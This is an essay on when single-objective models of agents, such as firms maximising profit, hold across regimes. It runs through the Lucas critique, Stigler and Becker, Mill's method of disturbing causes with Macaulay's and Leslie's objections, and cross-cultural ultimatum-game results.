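# Single-objective models of agent incentives: when one dominant objective is stable across contexts

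## What a single-objective model claims

A single-objective model predicts what a person or an organisation will do by assuming that it wants more of one thing, usually wealth or profit. Much of the economic theory of markets rests on such models, and AI safety researchers use them to predict how companies that build AI will trade speed against caution. They are appealing because anyone who knows what a firm wants and what its options are can work out its choice without asking anybody inside it. But when people test such a model in one setting and then apply it in another, such as after a new law or a change of owner, its assumption may no longer hold.

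### Objective, belief and constraint

Suppose a government offers firms a tax credit worth 10% of the price of new machines. An economist who assumes that firms want only profit predicts that they will buy more machines. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), by the economist Robert Lucas, showed that the size of the increase depends heavily on something other than what the firms want. In Lucas's model, all firms maximise the present value of their after-tax receipts, capital costs them 14% a year, and machines wear out at 15% a year.

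For example, a firm might buy a $100 machine, use it for a year and then sell it (the tax on profits does not affect the comparison). If there is never a credit, the firm pays $114 in price and interest and gets back $85 from the sale, so the year's use costs $29. A permanent credit cuts the purchase price to $90. But it also makes next year's new machines cheaper, so the used one sells for only $76.50, and the year's use costs $26.10, a saving of $2.90.

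Now suppose firms expect the credit to be on one year and off the next. A firm that buys in a year without the credit pays full price and later resells its machine in competition with discounted new ones, at a cost of $37.50. A firm that buys in a year with the credit gets the discount and resells against full-priced machines, at a cost of $17.60. The credit therefore saves $19.90, about seven times as much as before, and investment responds in proportion. Under a more realistic pattern, with the credit off for five years on average and on for one, Lucas put this ratio at about 4.5.

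Firms have the same *objective*, meaning the thing an agent is trying to get more of, under the temporary credit and the permanent one. On the day they buy with the credit, they also face the same *constraints*: the same price, interest rate and tax form. They differ in their *beliefs* about next year's tax law. That difference, rather than greater greed, explains why they respond about seven times as strongly to the temporary credit. A failed forecast is therefore not enough to reject a model's objective, because the modeller may have been wrong only about the agents' beliefs.

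### Three strengths of claim

The claim that firms pursue profit can mean quite different things. The strongest version is that profit is their only motive, and a single firm that deliberately gives up profit is enough to refute it. Francis Edgeworth made a claim of the same form about self-interest, which is broader than profit, when he wrote in 1881 that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest". Amartya Sen began with that sentence in *Rational Fools*, his critique of economists' picture of human beings.

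A more modest claim is that profit is the main motive, and that other motives exist but seldom decide a choice. A single sacrifice of profit is then only weak evidence against the claim, and testing it requires knowing how large such sacrifices are and how often they happen.

The weakest version leaves motives out. Agents act *as if* profit were the motive, whatever they intend; Milton Friedman defended this view partly on the ground that competition weeds out firms that act otherwise. (John Stuart Mill's older proposal, to reason from the desire for wealth and correct for other motives afterwards, treats the motive as real but not as the only one.)

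These claims fail under different conditions. Managers who really want profit will presumably still want it in a market without rivals. But if they only act as though they want it because rivals would otherwise ruin them, there is no basis for the prediction once the rivals are gone.

### Why "agents maximise utility" says so little

The claim that agents maximise utility is different from the claim that they pursue one dominant objective, and it is nearly empty. Economists once meant something definite by utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), they largely agreed that people sought pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings.

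In the modern theory, a utility is only a number that marks an option's place in a preference ranking. The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman illustrates this in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (2023) with a list on lined paper. Jill writes the options she prefers on higher rows and puts options she is indifferent between on the same row. Any assignment of numbers to rows that increases up the page is a utility function for Jill. Calling her a utility maximiser means that she never picks an option when she believes she can have one she ranks higher, which is true of both misers and philanthropists.

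The claim does have some content, because a ranking must be consistent. For example, someone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries must prefer cherries to strawberries. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (2024) shows that utility maximization adds two axioms to a theory of consumers who trade at their own subjective rates of exchange. Consumers whose rates satisfy these axioms always reach a point where they stop trading, while others may never reach one.

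However, a modeller who may redescribe the options at will can make even inconsistent preferences look consistent. In Hausman's example, Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, which is a circle. The circle disappears if the modeller treats "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" as separate options. Only a further principle about which differences should matter to Jack can rule out this redescription.

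The economist Robert Pollak (2002) similarly concluded in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics* that the standard assumptions of maximising behaviour and market equilibrium together have very few implications that evidence could refute. Pollak pointed out that Gary Becker, the Chicago economist who applied this approach to marriage and fertility, had himself argued that many textbook results about demand follow from the budget constraint alone, whether or not consumers maximise anything. But a claim that specifies what the ranking tracks, such as "this firm ranks its options by dollars of profit", can turn out to be false.

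### Dominance

A model that treats profit as a firm's single objective assumes that profit is *dominant*, meaning that the differences in profit between the available options outweigh all other motives in the choices under study. The model can still apply to firms that also care about other things, as most do.

A firm might want to keep its factory in the founder's home town and be willing to give up at most $5 million in profit to do so. If moving the factory would bring in an extra $50 million, profit alone correctly predicts the move, and the modeller does not need to know about the firm's attachment to the town. If moving would bring in only $2 million, profit alone still predicts a move, but the firm stays. More generally, if a firm will give up at most *k* in profit for its other aims, profit alone correctly predicts every choice in which the most profitable option beats the next by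 more than *k*. When the gap is smaller, the model is right only if the other aims favor the same option or are worth less to the firm than the gap.

Whether an objective is dominant depends on both the firm and the set of choices considered. An objective can dominate a firm's big decisions but not all its decisions taken together. A firm that gives up $2 million in each of thirty small decisions has forgone $60 million, and a model based on profit alone would have predicted none of those decisions.

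Laboratory economists face the same problem but can work around it. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, Vernon Smith (1980) started from the premise that people will always take more money over less when choosing takes no effort and other people's rewards do not matter to them. Real subjects find thinking and bargaining tiresome, may enjoy the game for its own sake, and may compare their winnings with their neighbours'. Experimenters therefore try to make the reward large relative to the effort of the task, and often keep each subject's payments private. In two of the auctions that Smith reports, every trader earned a five-cent commission per trade on top of any profit, so that even a break-even trade was worth making. Experimenters can raise the stakes until money dominates, whereas someone modelling a real firm has to accept whatever other motives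 are present.

A *regime* is a setting with its own rules, prices, ownership, competition and customs. A change of regime can undo dominance by shrinking the gap or by changing how much the firm will give up. For example, a subsidy for factories in poor towns might cut the gain from moving from $50 million to $3 million, so that the firm now stays even though its loyalties haven't changed. If ownership changes instead, the founder's heirs might give up $60 million for the town, while a lender who takes control after a default might give up nothing. An observer can infer little about either number under the new regime from a record of profit-seeking under the old one, particularly if the gap in every past choice was so wide that the firm's limit never affected the decision.

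### Stability and the Lucas critique

An objective is *stable* across two regimes if it predicts behaviour in both, even if the behaviour differs. Economists learned to distinguish stable objectives from stable behaviour largely through Lucas's essay, whose argument they now call the Lucas critique.

Its target was the large forecasting models of the time. Their builders used past data to estimate equations for how much people consume, invest and produce, then held the coefficients fixed while simulating new government policies. But the coefficients summarise people's decision rules, and sensible decision rules depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, which changes the decision rules and therefore the coefficients.

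The famous case is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In Lucas's version, sellers see the price of their own product but cannot tell at once whether demand for it has risen or whether all prices have. They produce more when prices outrun what they expected:

output = normal output + *a* × (inflation − expected inflation)

While policy keeps average inflation near 3%, sellers expect 3%, and the data show higher output in years when inflation is higher. If a government tries to exploit this pattern by raising average inflation to 8%, sellers will come to expect 8%, output will return to normal, and inflation will stay high. The coefficient *a* can also shift. If policy makes the general price level more erratic, sellers infer less from any one price rise and respond to it less. The sellers' goals stay the same throughout. The old equation may still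 forecast the next quarter quite well, but Lucas thought this was no evidence that it could be used to compare policies.

The remedy is to work out what people would do under the new policy from their objectives and constraints. This works only if the objective itself stays the same. The coefficient *a* depends partly on how willing sellers are to shift work from one period to another, and Lucas wrote that one would expect this willingness to be fairly stable across time and between similar economies, but his essay does not test this. The blog essay *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) calls it "mind-boggling" that Lucas and his followers should think their own models immune because they rest on "deep parameters" such as tastes and technology. The complaint seems fair. It is more plausible that motives are stable than that behaviour is, but this still has to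 be checked. Smith likewise concluded about laboratory experiments that only evidence can settle whether a law of behaviour carries over from one environment to another.

### Holding tastes fixed

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists treat tastes like the Rocky Mountains, as unchanging from year to year and the same for everyone. In their view, when behaviour changes or differs between people, economists should keep looking for an explanation in prices and incomes.

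The prices in Stigler and Becker's theory include hidden ones, because people want things they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill, rather than market goods as such. For example, someone who listens to more and more classical music is usually said to have developed a taste for it. In Stigler and Becker's account, the listener has always wanted musical appreciation, and each hour of listening builds skill that makes the next hour yield more of it. The hidden price of appreciation therefore falls, and the listener consumes more.

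With heroin, by contrast, each use erodes the user's capacity for euphoria, so a unit of euphoria takes more of the drug. If the user's demand for euphoria is insensitive to its cost, heroin use rises while euphoria falls. The account also predicts that a tax should reduce addicts' consumption of harmfully addictive goods less than it reduces consumption of beneficially addictive ones.

The standard objection is that this method can explain anything. If no price has visibly changed, the economist can posit a change in some hidden skill. Pollak observed that, for prediction, it is "mere semantics" whether one attributes a difference in behaviour to unobserved tastes or to unobserved household technology. Aleksander Ostapiuk (2026), in *The Unchanging Soul of Neoclassical Economics*, calls Becker's whole approach tautological, with core assumptions that no finding can refute. Stigler and Becker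 made a similar charge against appeals to changing tastes, which they said bring "endless degrees of freedom". Explanations based on prices and incomes, they argued, must fit the theory's other results, such as demand that falls as price rises. They also conceded that their thesis could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness.

Their reply works where someone can measure the hidden price separately. If a listening test can measure musical skill, its results could contradict the theory. If the only sign of the skill is the extra listening, the explanation only restates that people listen more. At least one direct test counts against the claim that tastes are alike across people. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: An Experimental Investigation* (2014), a field experiment, randomly changed people's opportunities, measured their confidence and their attitudes to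 risk and competition, and found considerable differences in preferences between individuals. Pollak notes that Becker's own later work rejects stable preferences and models how preferences form and change.

A profit model is easier to test than a taste model because accountants can measure profit without inferring it from the firm's choices. It loses that advantage once its defender explains each sacrifice of profit as an investment in "reputation" or "long-run value" that nobody has measured.

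### Whose objective

The relevant agents are individual people, firms in general, and two kinds of AI firm. A *developer* trains advanced AI models. A *deployer* builds a product or service on a model and offers it to users. One company can be both.

A model that gives a firm an objective treats the firm as a single agent, though the people inside it may not share that objective or even have one in common. Suppose three directors must choose between expanding, cutting prices and paying a dividend. The first ranks them expand, cut, pay; the second cut, pay, expand; the third pay, expand, cut. Each director is consistent, but a majority prefers expanding to cutting, cutting to paying, and paying to expanding. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens to the circular preferences of a confused individual. The board's decision may depend on the order in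 which the chair calls the votes.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. A firm may reliably pursue profit even though its salespeople want commissions, its engineers want interesting problems and its chief executive wants fame. This can happen when pay and promotion reward each of them for making money for the firm. If the bonus scheme changes, the firm may start to pursue something else, even though its employees want the same things as before.

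## Mill's argument for reasoning from the desire for wealth

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of single-objective models in an 1836 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844). He argued that political economy, as economics was then called, treats man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge which means will bring it. Mill knew that people want other things, and remarked that no economist was ever "so absurd" as to think otherwise. He proposed working out what people would do if they cared only about wealth, then correcting the answer.

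Mill included two other motives in the theory from the start: aversion to labour and the desire to enjoy costly things now. He argued that these two always impede the pursuit of wealth, since getting wealth takes work and accumulating it takes restraint, while other motives conflict with it only occasionally. Mill's economic agent therefore wants as much wealth as possible for as little labour and self-denial as possible.

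The argument has five steps:

1. Where several motives act together, an investigator must study each one alone and then combine their effects.
2. In some departments of life, wealth is the "main and acknowledged end".
3. In those departments, treating wealth as the only end comes nearer to the truth than any equally simple hypothesis.
4. The investigator can then allow for the remaining motives and circumstances, which Mill called *disturbing causes*, as an engineer allows for friction.
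5. Comparing the corrected prediction with events will reveal causes that the investigator has missed.

Mill thought social scientists had to proceed this way because they can rarely experiment. To learn from observation alone how tariffs affect national wealth, they would need two nations alike in every respect except their tariffs, and he doubted they would ever find such a pair. But they can observe single motives, largely by looking into their own minds, so he thought they should reason from what they know about motives to events. Mill called this the *a priori* method, although he held that knowledge of motives also comes from experience and that the method does without experience only of the particular case.

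This reasoning yields a *tendency*, the effect a cause would have if nothing else modified it. Mill denied that a rising balloon is an exception to the law of gravity. He held that it tends to fall like every other heavy body, but the air prevents it. The air also slows every falling stone, though people don't consider the stone an exception. Mill concluded that disturbing causes are probably at work in many of the cases that seem to fit a theory, as well as in those that plainly don't.

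### Whether motives add like forces

Mill's model for combining causes was astronomy. Astronomers explain a planet's orbit by working out the pull towards the sun and the planet's motion along a straight line, then combining the two. Applied to motives, the same method might start with the seventy hours a week that a shopkeeper would work from the desire for wealth alone, subtract ten for love of family, and add five for a wish to oblige the neighbours, so that the shop opens for sixty-five hours.

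In *A System of Logic* (1843), his treatise on scientific method, Mill held that a complex social effect is "precisely" the sum of the effects of its separate circumstances. He reasoned that people who come together in society keep the properties they had as individuals, unlike hydrogen and oxygen, which combine into a new substance, water, with properties that neither of them has.

That may be true, but it concerns how people combine into groups, and doesn't show that two motives inside one person add up. The Irish economist T. E. Cliffe Leslie gave an apparent counterexample in *On the Philosophical Method of Political Economy* (1876). The love of distinction leads one man to make a fortune and another to spend one. It can strengthen the desire for wealth or work against it, depending on what a society admires, so it can't be given a fixed sign in the sum. Later experiments in which payment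 weakened people's other motives raise the same problem for Mill, because the size of one motive depended on the presence of another.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has described the general form of this problem. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), she pointed out that swallowing an acid poison may kill a person, and so may swallowing an alkaline one, but swallowing both may do no harm. Someone who knew only what each poison does alone would be badly wrong about the combination. In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), Cartwright read Mill's tendencies as claims about *capacities*, meaning powers that a cause carries from one situation to another, as aspirin carries its power to relieve headaches. Studying causes one at a time is useful only if they have such capacities. No single test can establish that they do, because the claim is about what the cause contributes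 in other situations. The desire for wealth has such a capacity only if its influence is stable across regimes.

Hausman, in *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics*, is more sympathetic to Mill. He argues that many basic principles of economics make sense as inexact laws or statements of tendencies, and that most of the ways economists actually test theories are scientifically acceptable.

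Mill could also reply that he needs only some known rule for combining motives, not simple addition. This reply keeps his conclusion but gives up much of his reason for it. A doctor can use a table of drug interactions to predict the effect of two drugs together, but somebody had to compile that table by observing patients who took both. If motives interact in the same way, knowing each one in isolation is not enough, and the investigator needs the experience of particular combinations that Mill thought too scarce to build a social science on.

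### Macaulay's attack on a deduction from self-interest

Mill applied the theory only to conduct in which wealth is at least the principal object, so he needed a way to identify such conduct. His father's famous failure in a neighbouring subject had shown how easily a theorist could get this wrong.

James Mill's *Essay on Government* deduced the proper form of government from self-interest. People will take what they want from others if they are strong enough, so societies need governments. A king or an aristocracy is strong enough, and has the same human nature as everybody else, so it will plunder its subjects. Because such rulers' desire for power over others has no limit, they will go on until their subjects have only a bare subsistence and live in terror. Only rulers whom the community can hold to account will govern in its interest.

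The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked this deduction in an 1829 review, later reprinted in *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays; Vol. 2*. He wrote that some hundreds of absolute princes had reigned in Europe over the previous two centuries, and he challenged anyone to name one who fitted the description. James Mill had admitted that the Danes were well governed under an absolute king. Mill thought this was a reason to rely on deduction, since experience appeared divided, but Macaulay took it as proof that the theory was false.

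Macaulay also showed how much the result depended on the theorist's choice of motive. In another work, James Mill had called the pain of other people's disapproval one of the worst a person can suffer. Macaulay used that premise to build a mock proof that no ruler will ever hurt the people, because hurting them brings their disapproval, their disapproval is painful, and rulers avoid pain. The reasoning is as good as that in the *Essay on Government*, but it leads to the opposite conclusion.

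Macaulay next objected to the word "self-interest". If it covers whatever a person wants, the statement that everyone acts from self-interest is true but predicts nothing. (The claim that agents maximise utility is nearly empty for a similar reason.) If the word means something narrower, such as a desire for other people's property, the statement has consequences but is no longer true of everyone. According to Macaulay, James Mill got agreement to the broad statement and then reasoned from the narrow one.

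Macaulay thought a theorist could not even say which motive is usually stronger in a single person. Almost anyone in financial distress would endure a few sneers for a great sum of money, but almost nobody in comfort would accept public contempt for a trifle. Which motive is stronger, a question close to the idea of dominance, depends on how much reputation is at stake, how much money is on offer and the person's circumstances. Macaulay added that a motive does not determine how a person will act. A ruler who wants riches may free trade to have more to tax later, and one who wants applause may start a war.

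### What the younger Mill concluded

Macaulay wanted a science of politics based on history and present facts, with no deduction from human nature. Winch (1966) recounts in *James Mill on Method* that J. S. Mill accepted Macaulay's criticism that his father's premises were too narrow, but still held that politics must be a deductive science. *Mill's System of Logic* quotes his complaint that Macaulay's idea of science would have excluded Newton and Laplace.

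In the *Logic*, Mill criticized his father's school for reasoning about society as if it were geometry. In geometry, whatever follows from a single principle is true, because one theorem never counteracts another. Social causes can counteract one another, so the effect expected from one cause may never happen.

Mill first gave the premise its most charitable reading. Some rulers may be selfless, but the theory requires only that most members of any governing body, or most kings in a long succession, act mainly from personal interest. He thought even this was untrue, because rulers absorb the feelings and habits of their community and class and follow their predecessors' maxims, sometimes for long periods and against their own interest. He was harsher on the claim that only accountability can align rulers' interests with those of their subjects. Medieval kings who suppressed anarchy, for example,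 served their subjects while strengthening themselves.

The school of Mill's father made allowances when it applied the theory, but Mill answered that "it is not allowances that are wanted." He argued that someone who builds a science on one or two causes and leaves the rest to guesswork will study those causes closely and probably underrate the others.

This verdict is awkward for Mill's own economics, which also starts from one main motive and adds corrections later. Mill replied that economics and government differ in fact. He thought production and exchange depend mainly, and in the first instance, on the desire for wealth, while differences in national character are secondary. In government, the character of the people matters at every step, so he concluded that there could be no separate science of government. His defence of economics therefore rests on an empirical claim about how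 large the other causes are. His method does not establish that claim, and his own later work casts doubt on how widely it holds.

### Custom and competition

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill criticized English economists for writing as if competition actually produces every effect it tends to produce. He had in mind cases where custom decided the outcome even though nothing prevented people from competing. He did not mean monopolies or price controls, for which economists had always made allowances.

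Some of his cases come from farming. Under the métayer system, common in parts of Europe, the landlord took a fixed share of the crop instead of rent. The share was usually half, though around Naples it was two-thirds. It was the same for every farm in a district, and nobody thought of offering or asking for anything else. Other cases come from the most commercial parts of English life. Retail shops in the same town charged different prices for the same article, and sometimes one shop charged different customers different prices, although wholesale traders in the great commodities faced a single market price. Physicians and barristers charged nearly invariable fees even though their professions were crowded. An extra physician left the others with fewer patients but did not lower the fee.

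Some of these cases are consistent with a dominant desire for wealth. A physician who keeps to the customary fee may want money as much as anyone, and may believe that patients distrust a cheap doctor. In that case custom limits what the physician can charge, but the objective is still wealth, as Mill's theory assumes. But Mill also described towns in continental Europe where charges stayed high because nobody with capital bothered to undercut them. The people who could have made a fortune that way preferred "to make less profit by it in a more quiet way", so wealth was not their dominant objective, even in business.

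Mill told his readers to apply this correction to the rest of the book, whether or not he repeated it. Walter Bagehot, who edited *The Economist*, wanted to build the restriction into the theory itself. In *The Postulates of English Political Economy* (1876), he argued that the causes economists study are the main ones only in "a society of grown-up competitive commerce" such as England. There, an economist may reasonably treat all the other causes as friction. Elsewhere, one of those other causes may be the strongest, and calling it friction hides this. Bagehot wanted the theory's "frontiers marked", and proposed to show where each of its assumptions holds. He also expected the theory to apply more widely over time, because he saw large-scale competitive trade spreading from country to country.

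Leslie doubted that the theory held even in England. Bagehot defended the assumption that workers and capital move from worse-paid employments to better-paid ones. Leslie replied that nobody in a large economy knows which employments those are. Just to judge next season's price of cotton, a manufacturer had to consider stocks in Liverpool, harvests in America, India and Egypt, foreign demand for calico, the prices of other cloths and the rate of interest. Bankers, who supposedly steered capital to the most profitable trades, had recently lent heavily to firms that collapsed. This is a good objection to the prediction that profits become equal across trades, but it concerns what traders believe and can find out, and they might still want nothing but profit.

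### One desire or many

Leslie mainly criticized the claim that a single desire for wealth exists. He regarded the phrase as a label for many different wants that have little in common except that their objects have a price. Hunger and thirst were its earliest forms. Herding peoples wanted cattle, and farming peoples wanted land. In Leslie's day the wish to own land was a national passion in France, while in England only a limited number of people felt it. Rich men in Asia kept much of their fortune in jewels, which he traced to long periods of insecurity, when people needed wealth they could bury or carry away.

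The same label also covers opposite kinds of conduct. Leslie wrote that the robber baron and the merchant he tortured may have had the same motives, and so may the spendthrift and the man who works hard to afford the same pleasures. If so, we cannot tell from people's desire for wealth whether they will work, save, steal or go to war.

A defender of Mill can answer part of this. Money buys most things, so an economist can often ignore what a seller wants it for. Suppose two farmers have wheat to sell, and one is saving for a field while the other wants wine. Both will sell to the highest bidder, and a model that treats them as wanting money predicts both choices correctly. The baron and the merchant differ mainly in their constraints, since only the baron has soldiers.

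This answer fails when people want something for its own sake. Leslie observed that in both England and France, love of land raised its price out of proportion to the income it yielded. A buyer who wanted only wealth would invest in something that pays better. If love of land spread or faded, land prices would change even if incomes, interest rates and the general desire for wealth stayed the same. Mill's simplification is therefore close to the truth for people who trade to get money, but may be far from it for people who spend money on the thing they care about.

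Leslie also objected to Mill's two permanent counter-motives, the desire for luxuries and the dislike of labour. He pointed out that the desire for luxuries is one of the strongest reasons people seek wealth, so it makes little sense to list it as an opposing force. Dislike of labour, likewise, has inspired many inventions. Adam Smith told of a boy who improved the steam engine to save himself work. The objection about labour does little to weaken Mill's theory, because an agent who wants the most wealth for the least labour would want to invent labour-saving devices. The objection about luxuries is more serious, because the same desire pushes people to earn and discourages them from saving, and the theory must specify how strongly it does each.

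Leslie then asked on what grounds Mill could admit two opposing motives and leave out the rest. In his *Principles*, Mill himself used love of distinction, of power and of country life to explain wages and the choice of occupations. Mill singled out the two motives because they always accompany the pursuit of wealth, while the others conflict with it only at times. But a motive that rarely acts may still be decisive when it does. Someone who turns down a highly paid job abroad out of love for their country may give up more money by that choice than through years of ordinary idleness.

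### Disturbing causes and a rent held at 80

Mill wanted economists to calculate the effects of disturbing causes rather than guess at them. Engineers had once accounted for friction by subtracting a rough amount from the results of theory, and later learned to calculate it. He expected economists to do the same, because disturbing causes have laws of their own.

According to Mill, some disturbances work through the desire for wealth itself, as when an unusual local circumstance changes what is profitable. The economist can add these to the theory as further theorems. Others come from "some other law of human nature", such as habit or affection. These belong to another science, and Mill warned that the "mere political economist", who has studied nothing else, will fail when he tries to apply his theory to practice.

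A farm's rent shows how much this concession matters. Suppose competition among tenants would set the rent at 100 a year, but custom holds it at 80. On Mill's account, the tendency towards 100 is real, and custom offsets 20 of it. If custom weakens and nothing else changes, his method predicts that the rent will not fall and will rise to 100 at most. This prediction is useful because someone who looked only at past rents might expect the rent to stay at 80.

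The method does not predict how far the rent will rise, or when, because that depends on how the custom works. If the landlord feels some obligation to the tenant, half as much obligation might mean half the discount, and a rent of 90. Suppose instead that the landlord feels no obligation, but the neighbours punish any increase by withholding help and goodwill worth 30 a year. Raising the rent to 100 would gain 20 and lose 30, so it stays at 80. It also stays at 80 if the penalty falls to 21, but jumps to 100 if the penalty falls to 15. In this case the custom can weaken for years without affecting the rent, and then stop holding it down within a season.

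Both versions produce the same rent of 80 before the change, so the economist cannot use past rents to tell them apart. To choose between them, the economist has to know what the landlord feels and what the neighbours do, knowledge that Mill assigned to other sciences. He proposed one of these sciences himself, a science of character he called *ethology*, and admitted that it was still in its infancy.

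Even the direction of the change can be predicted only if the competitive rent does not change. Tenants who trust that their rent is fixed may drain and manure the fields, and the figure of 100 may be for land in that condition. Once they expect the landlord to raise the rent whenever they improve the land, they may stop. If the neglected land would fetch only 75, the end of the custom eventually lowers the rent. An economist could foresee this using economics alone, because the tenants are protecting their own money. Mill wanted to bring disturbances of this kind inside the theory.

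Mill also notes that customary rents in India once limited what the state, as landlord, could take from peasant farmers. Its officials got around the limit by adding new charges, each with its own name and pretext, until some peasants owed thirty or forty separate items besides the rent. On the farm above, a landlord might do the same by leaving the rent at 80 and adding 20 in fees. The recorded rent would still follow custom, but the desire for wealth would determine the total the tenant paid.

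Mill accepted these limits. In the *Logic* he called social science a science "only of tendencies", and compared it with calculating the motion of three bodies that attract one another by gravity. Astronomers could not do this with complete precision, and a society contains thousands of conflicting tendencies. He still thought knowing the tendencies was valuable, because a government can encourage the good ones and obstruct the bad ones without foreseeing the exact result.

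### Checking the theory against events

Since investigators can never be sure that they have listed every cause, Mill told them to compare their predictions with what happened. A mismatch may be the only sign of a cause they have overlooked. Sometimes it even shows that the premises left out the most important part of the explanation. He warned that the more rigorous a deduction is, the less likely its author is to suspect such an omission.

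Leslie thought economists used disturbing causes to avoid this kind of test. They protected the supposed law that profits tend to equality with phrases such as "making allowance for friction", because they could then attribute any unequal profits to friction. The rent example is open to the same abuse, since an economist can attribute a rise in the rent to competition and a rent that stays at 80 to custom.

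Mill held that an economist who can't explain a result must either find the particular circumstance responsible or revise the theory. He also held that anyone who wants to advise a country must first be able to explain the main facts of its present trade and industry, and show that the causes they cite exist there. He conceded that a direct test is seldom possible, because the only case exactly like the one at hand is the case itself, and its outcome comes too late to help. So economists have to test indirectly, by checking other predictions that follow from the same laws.

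Mill seems to have given more weight over time to checking the hypothesis against actual cases. In the essay, he called this "no part of the business of science", only of its application. Seven years later, in the *Logic*, he wrote that confidence in a deductive science rests on the agreement between its results and observation.

In the first edition of his book (1992), Hausman tried to say when economists can legitimately blame interference for a generalisation's failure. He proposed that a qualified generalisation should be reliable within its range, that adding specific qualifications should make it more reliable, and that economists should usually be able to identify what interfered when it fails. By this standard, custom explains the rent of 80 only if there is evidence of the custom apart from the rent, such as reports of neighbours shunning a landlord who charged more.

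### Whether the premises are true

Mill compared economics with geometry, which starts from a line that has length but no breadth. Economists likewise start from an "arbitrary definition of man", and their premises "might be totally without foundation in fact". But he wrote that the reasoning is "mere trifling" if the assumed circumstances resemble nothing real.

Nassau Senior, who held the first chair of political economy at Oxford, disliked this way of putting it. He thought every human being desires additional wealth with as little sacrifice as possible, and, in a passage that Leslie quotes, compared this desire's place in economics to that of gravitation in physics. In lectures published in 1852, he suggested amending Mill's assumption to say that all people desire wealth and costly enjoyment at all times, rather than that they desire nothing else. In his view, this would replace an arbitrary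 assumption with a truth and leave the later reasoning just as secure.

Senior's amended premise is easier to believe, but it supports fewer conclusions. The landlord who charges 80 also desires wealth at all times. To deduce that the rent will be 100, an economist has to assume that the desire for wealth dominates this choice, and Senior's wording leaves that assumption out.

John Elliott Cairnes, a follower of Mill, took a position between Mill's and Senior's. In *The Character and Logical Method of Political Economy*, he agreed with Senior that the premises are facts, but agreed with Mill that the conclusions are hypothetical, since other causes may always interfere. He also thought economists had an advantage over physicists, because they know the ultimate causes in their subject from the outset. Leslie disputed this advantage. Cairnes had listed the desire for physical well-being, and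 for wealth as a means to it, as the first of these causes, and Leslie objected that the two desires often conflict. A worker who ruins their health for higher pay is an example.

Readers still disagree about whether Mill thought the desire for wealth was universal. He called wealth a "universal object" of desire in the *Principles*, and in the *Logic* he described the preference for a greater gain over a smaller one as a familiar psychological law. Leslie read him as a product of the abstract school who never fully left its influence. The economist Joseph Persky defended a richer reading in *The Ethology of Homo Economicus* (1995). In that reading, Mill's economic man cares about accumulation, leisure, luxury and having children, and institutions shape how he pursues them.

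The *Logic* supports Persky on the main point. Mill complained there that English economists relied on assumptions about human nature "calculated only for Great Britain and the United States". He said they could hardly imagine a shopkeeper who cared more for ease or vanity than for gain, though such shopkeepers were familiar to anyone who knew continental Europe. He seems to have believed that nearly everyone wants wealth, but that the strength of this desire relative to other desires varies between peoples. If so, the desire for wealth exists everywhere but is the dominant objective only in some places.

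Mill was more confident that his method could handle changes in institutions. English economists assumed that labourers, capitalists and landlords were three separate classes, free to bargain with one another. He listed places where this was false, such as slave societies, where landlords owned the workers, and parts of France, where farm workers owned the land. The English conclusions fail there, but he thought an economist could replace the premises about property and again reason from the desire for wealth. Economists can therefore use his method to adapt a theory to a change in law or ownership, as long as people's motives stay roughly the same. If the change also alters what people care about, they need the science of character that Mill hoped for but never wrote.

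Many later economists kept Mill's starting point but paid less attention to his warning about the "mere political economist". They aimed at a theory that would cover the whole economic realm by itself. In the *Introduction* (2023) to the new edition of his book, Hausman judges that this commitment to a "separate science" has little justification and notes that its influence is waning. He argues that insisting every acceptable theory do without the other social sciences leads to stagnation. An economist who followed that rule could say that the rent of 80 tends towards 100, but could not study the custom holding it down.

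## Whether people pursue money in every setting

Mill believed that the desire for wealth was stronger in some peoples than in others, but he thought social scientists could rarely experiment, so he could not measure the difference. Economists now run small experiments in which they give people in different settings the same choice, with the same real money at stake, and see whether their decisions differ. If money is the dominant objective everywhere, and people have the same beliefs about one another, the decisions should be alike.

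### Fifteen small societies

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another (the responder). Both keep their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. A responder who wants only money accepts any offer above zero, so a proposer who wants only money, and expects the same of the responder, offers as little as possible. University students rarely play like this. On average they offer 40–45% of the money, and they reject about half of all offers of 20%.

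In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga, who farm by slash-and-burn in the Peruvian Amazon, offered much less than students in the ultimatum game and almost never refused an offer. To find out whether they were an exception, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, ran the game with 564 pairs in fifteen small societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided at least a day's wages.

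| Society | Livelihood | Pairs | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | slash-and-burn farming | 21 | 26% | 1 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | foraging | 55 | 33% | 13 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | slash-and-burn farming | 70 | 37% | 0 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | foraging and gardening | 30 | 43% | 8 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | farming and foraging | 51 | 48% | 0 |

The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia made the highest average offer, 57%. They divided packs of cigarettes instead of money because the researcher wanted to avoid any appearance of gambling.

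The money model correctly predicted responders' behaviour in about half of the societies. In some cases this was a weak test. The Aché, for example, received hardly any low offers. But nearly half of the offers to Tsimane responders were 30% or less, and the responders accepted every one. The Au, by contrast, refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. Among the Au, accepting a gift can create an obligation to repay it, so a generous offer may be worth less to the responder than the amount offered.

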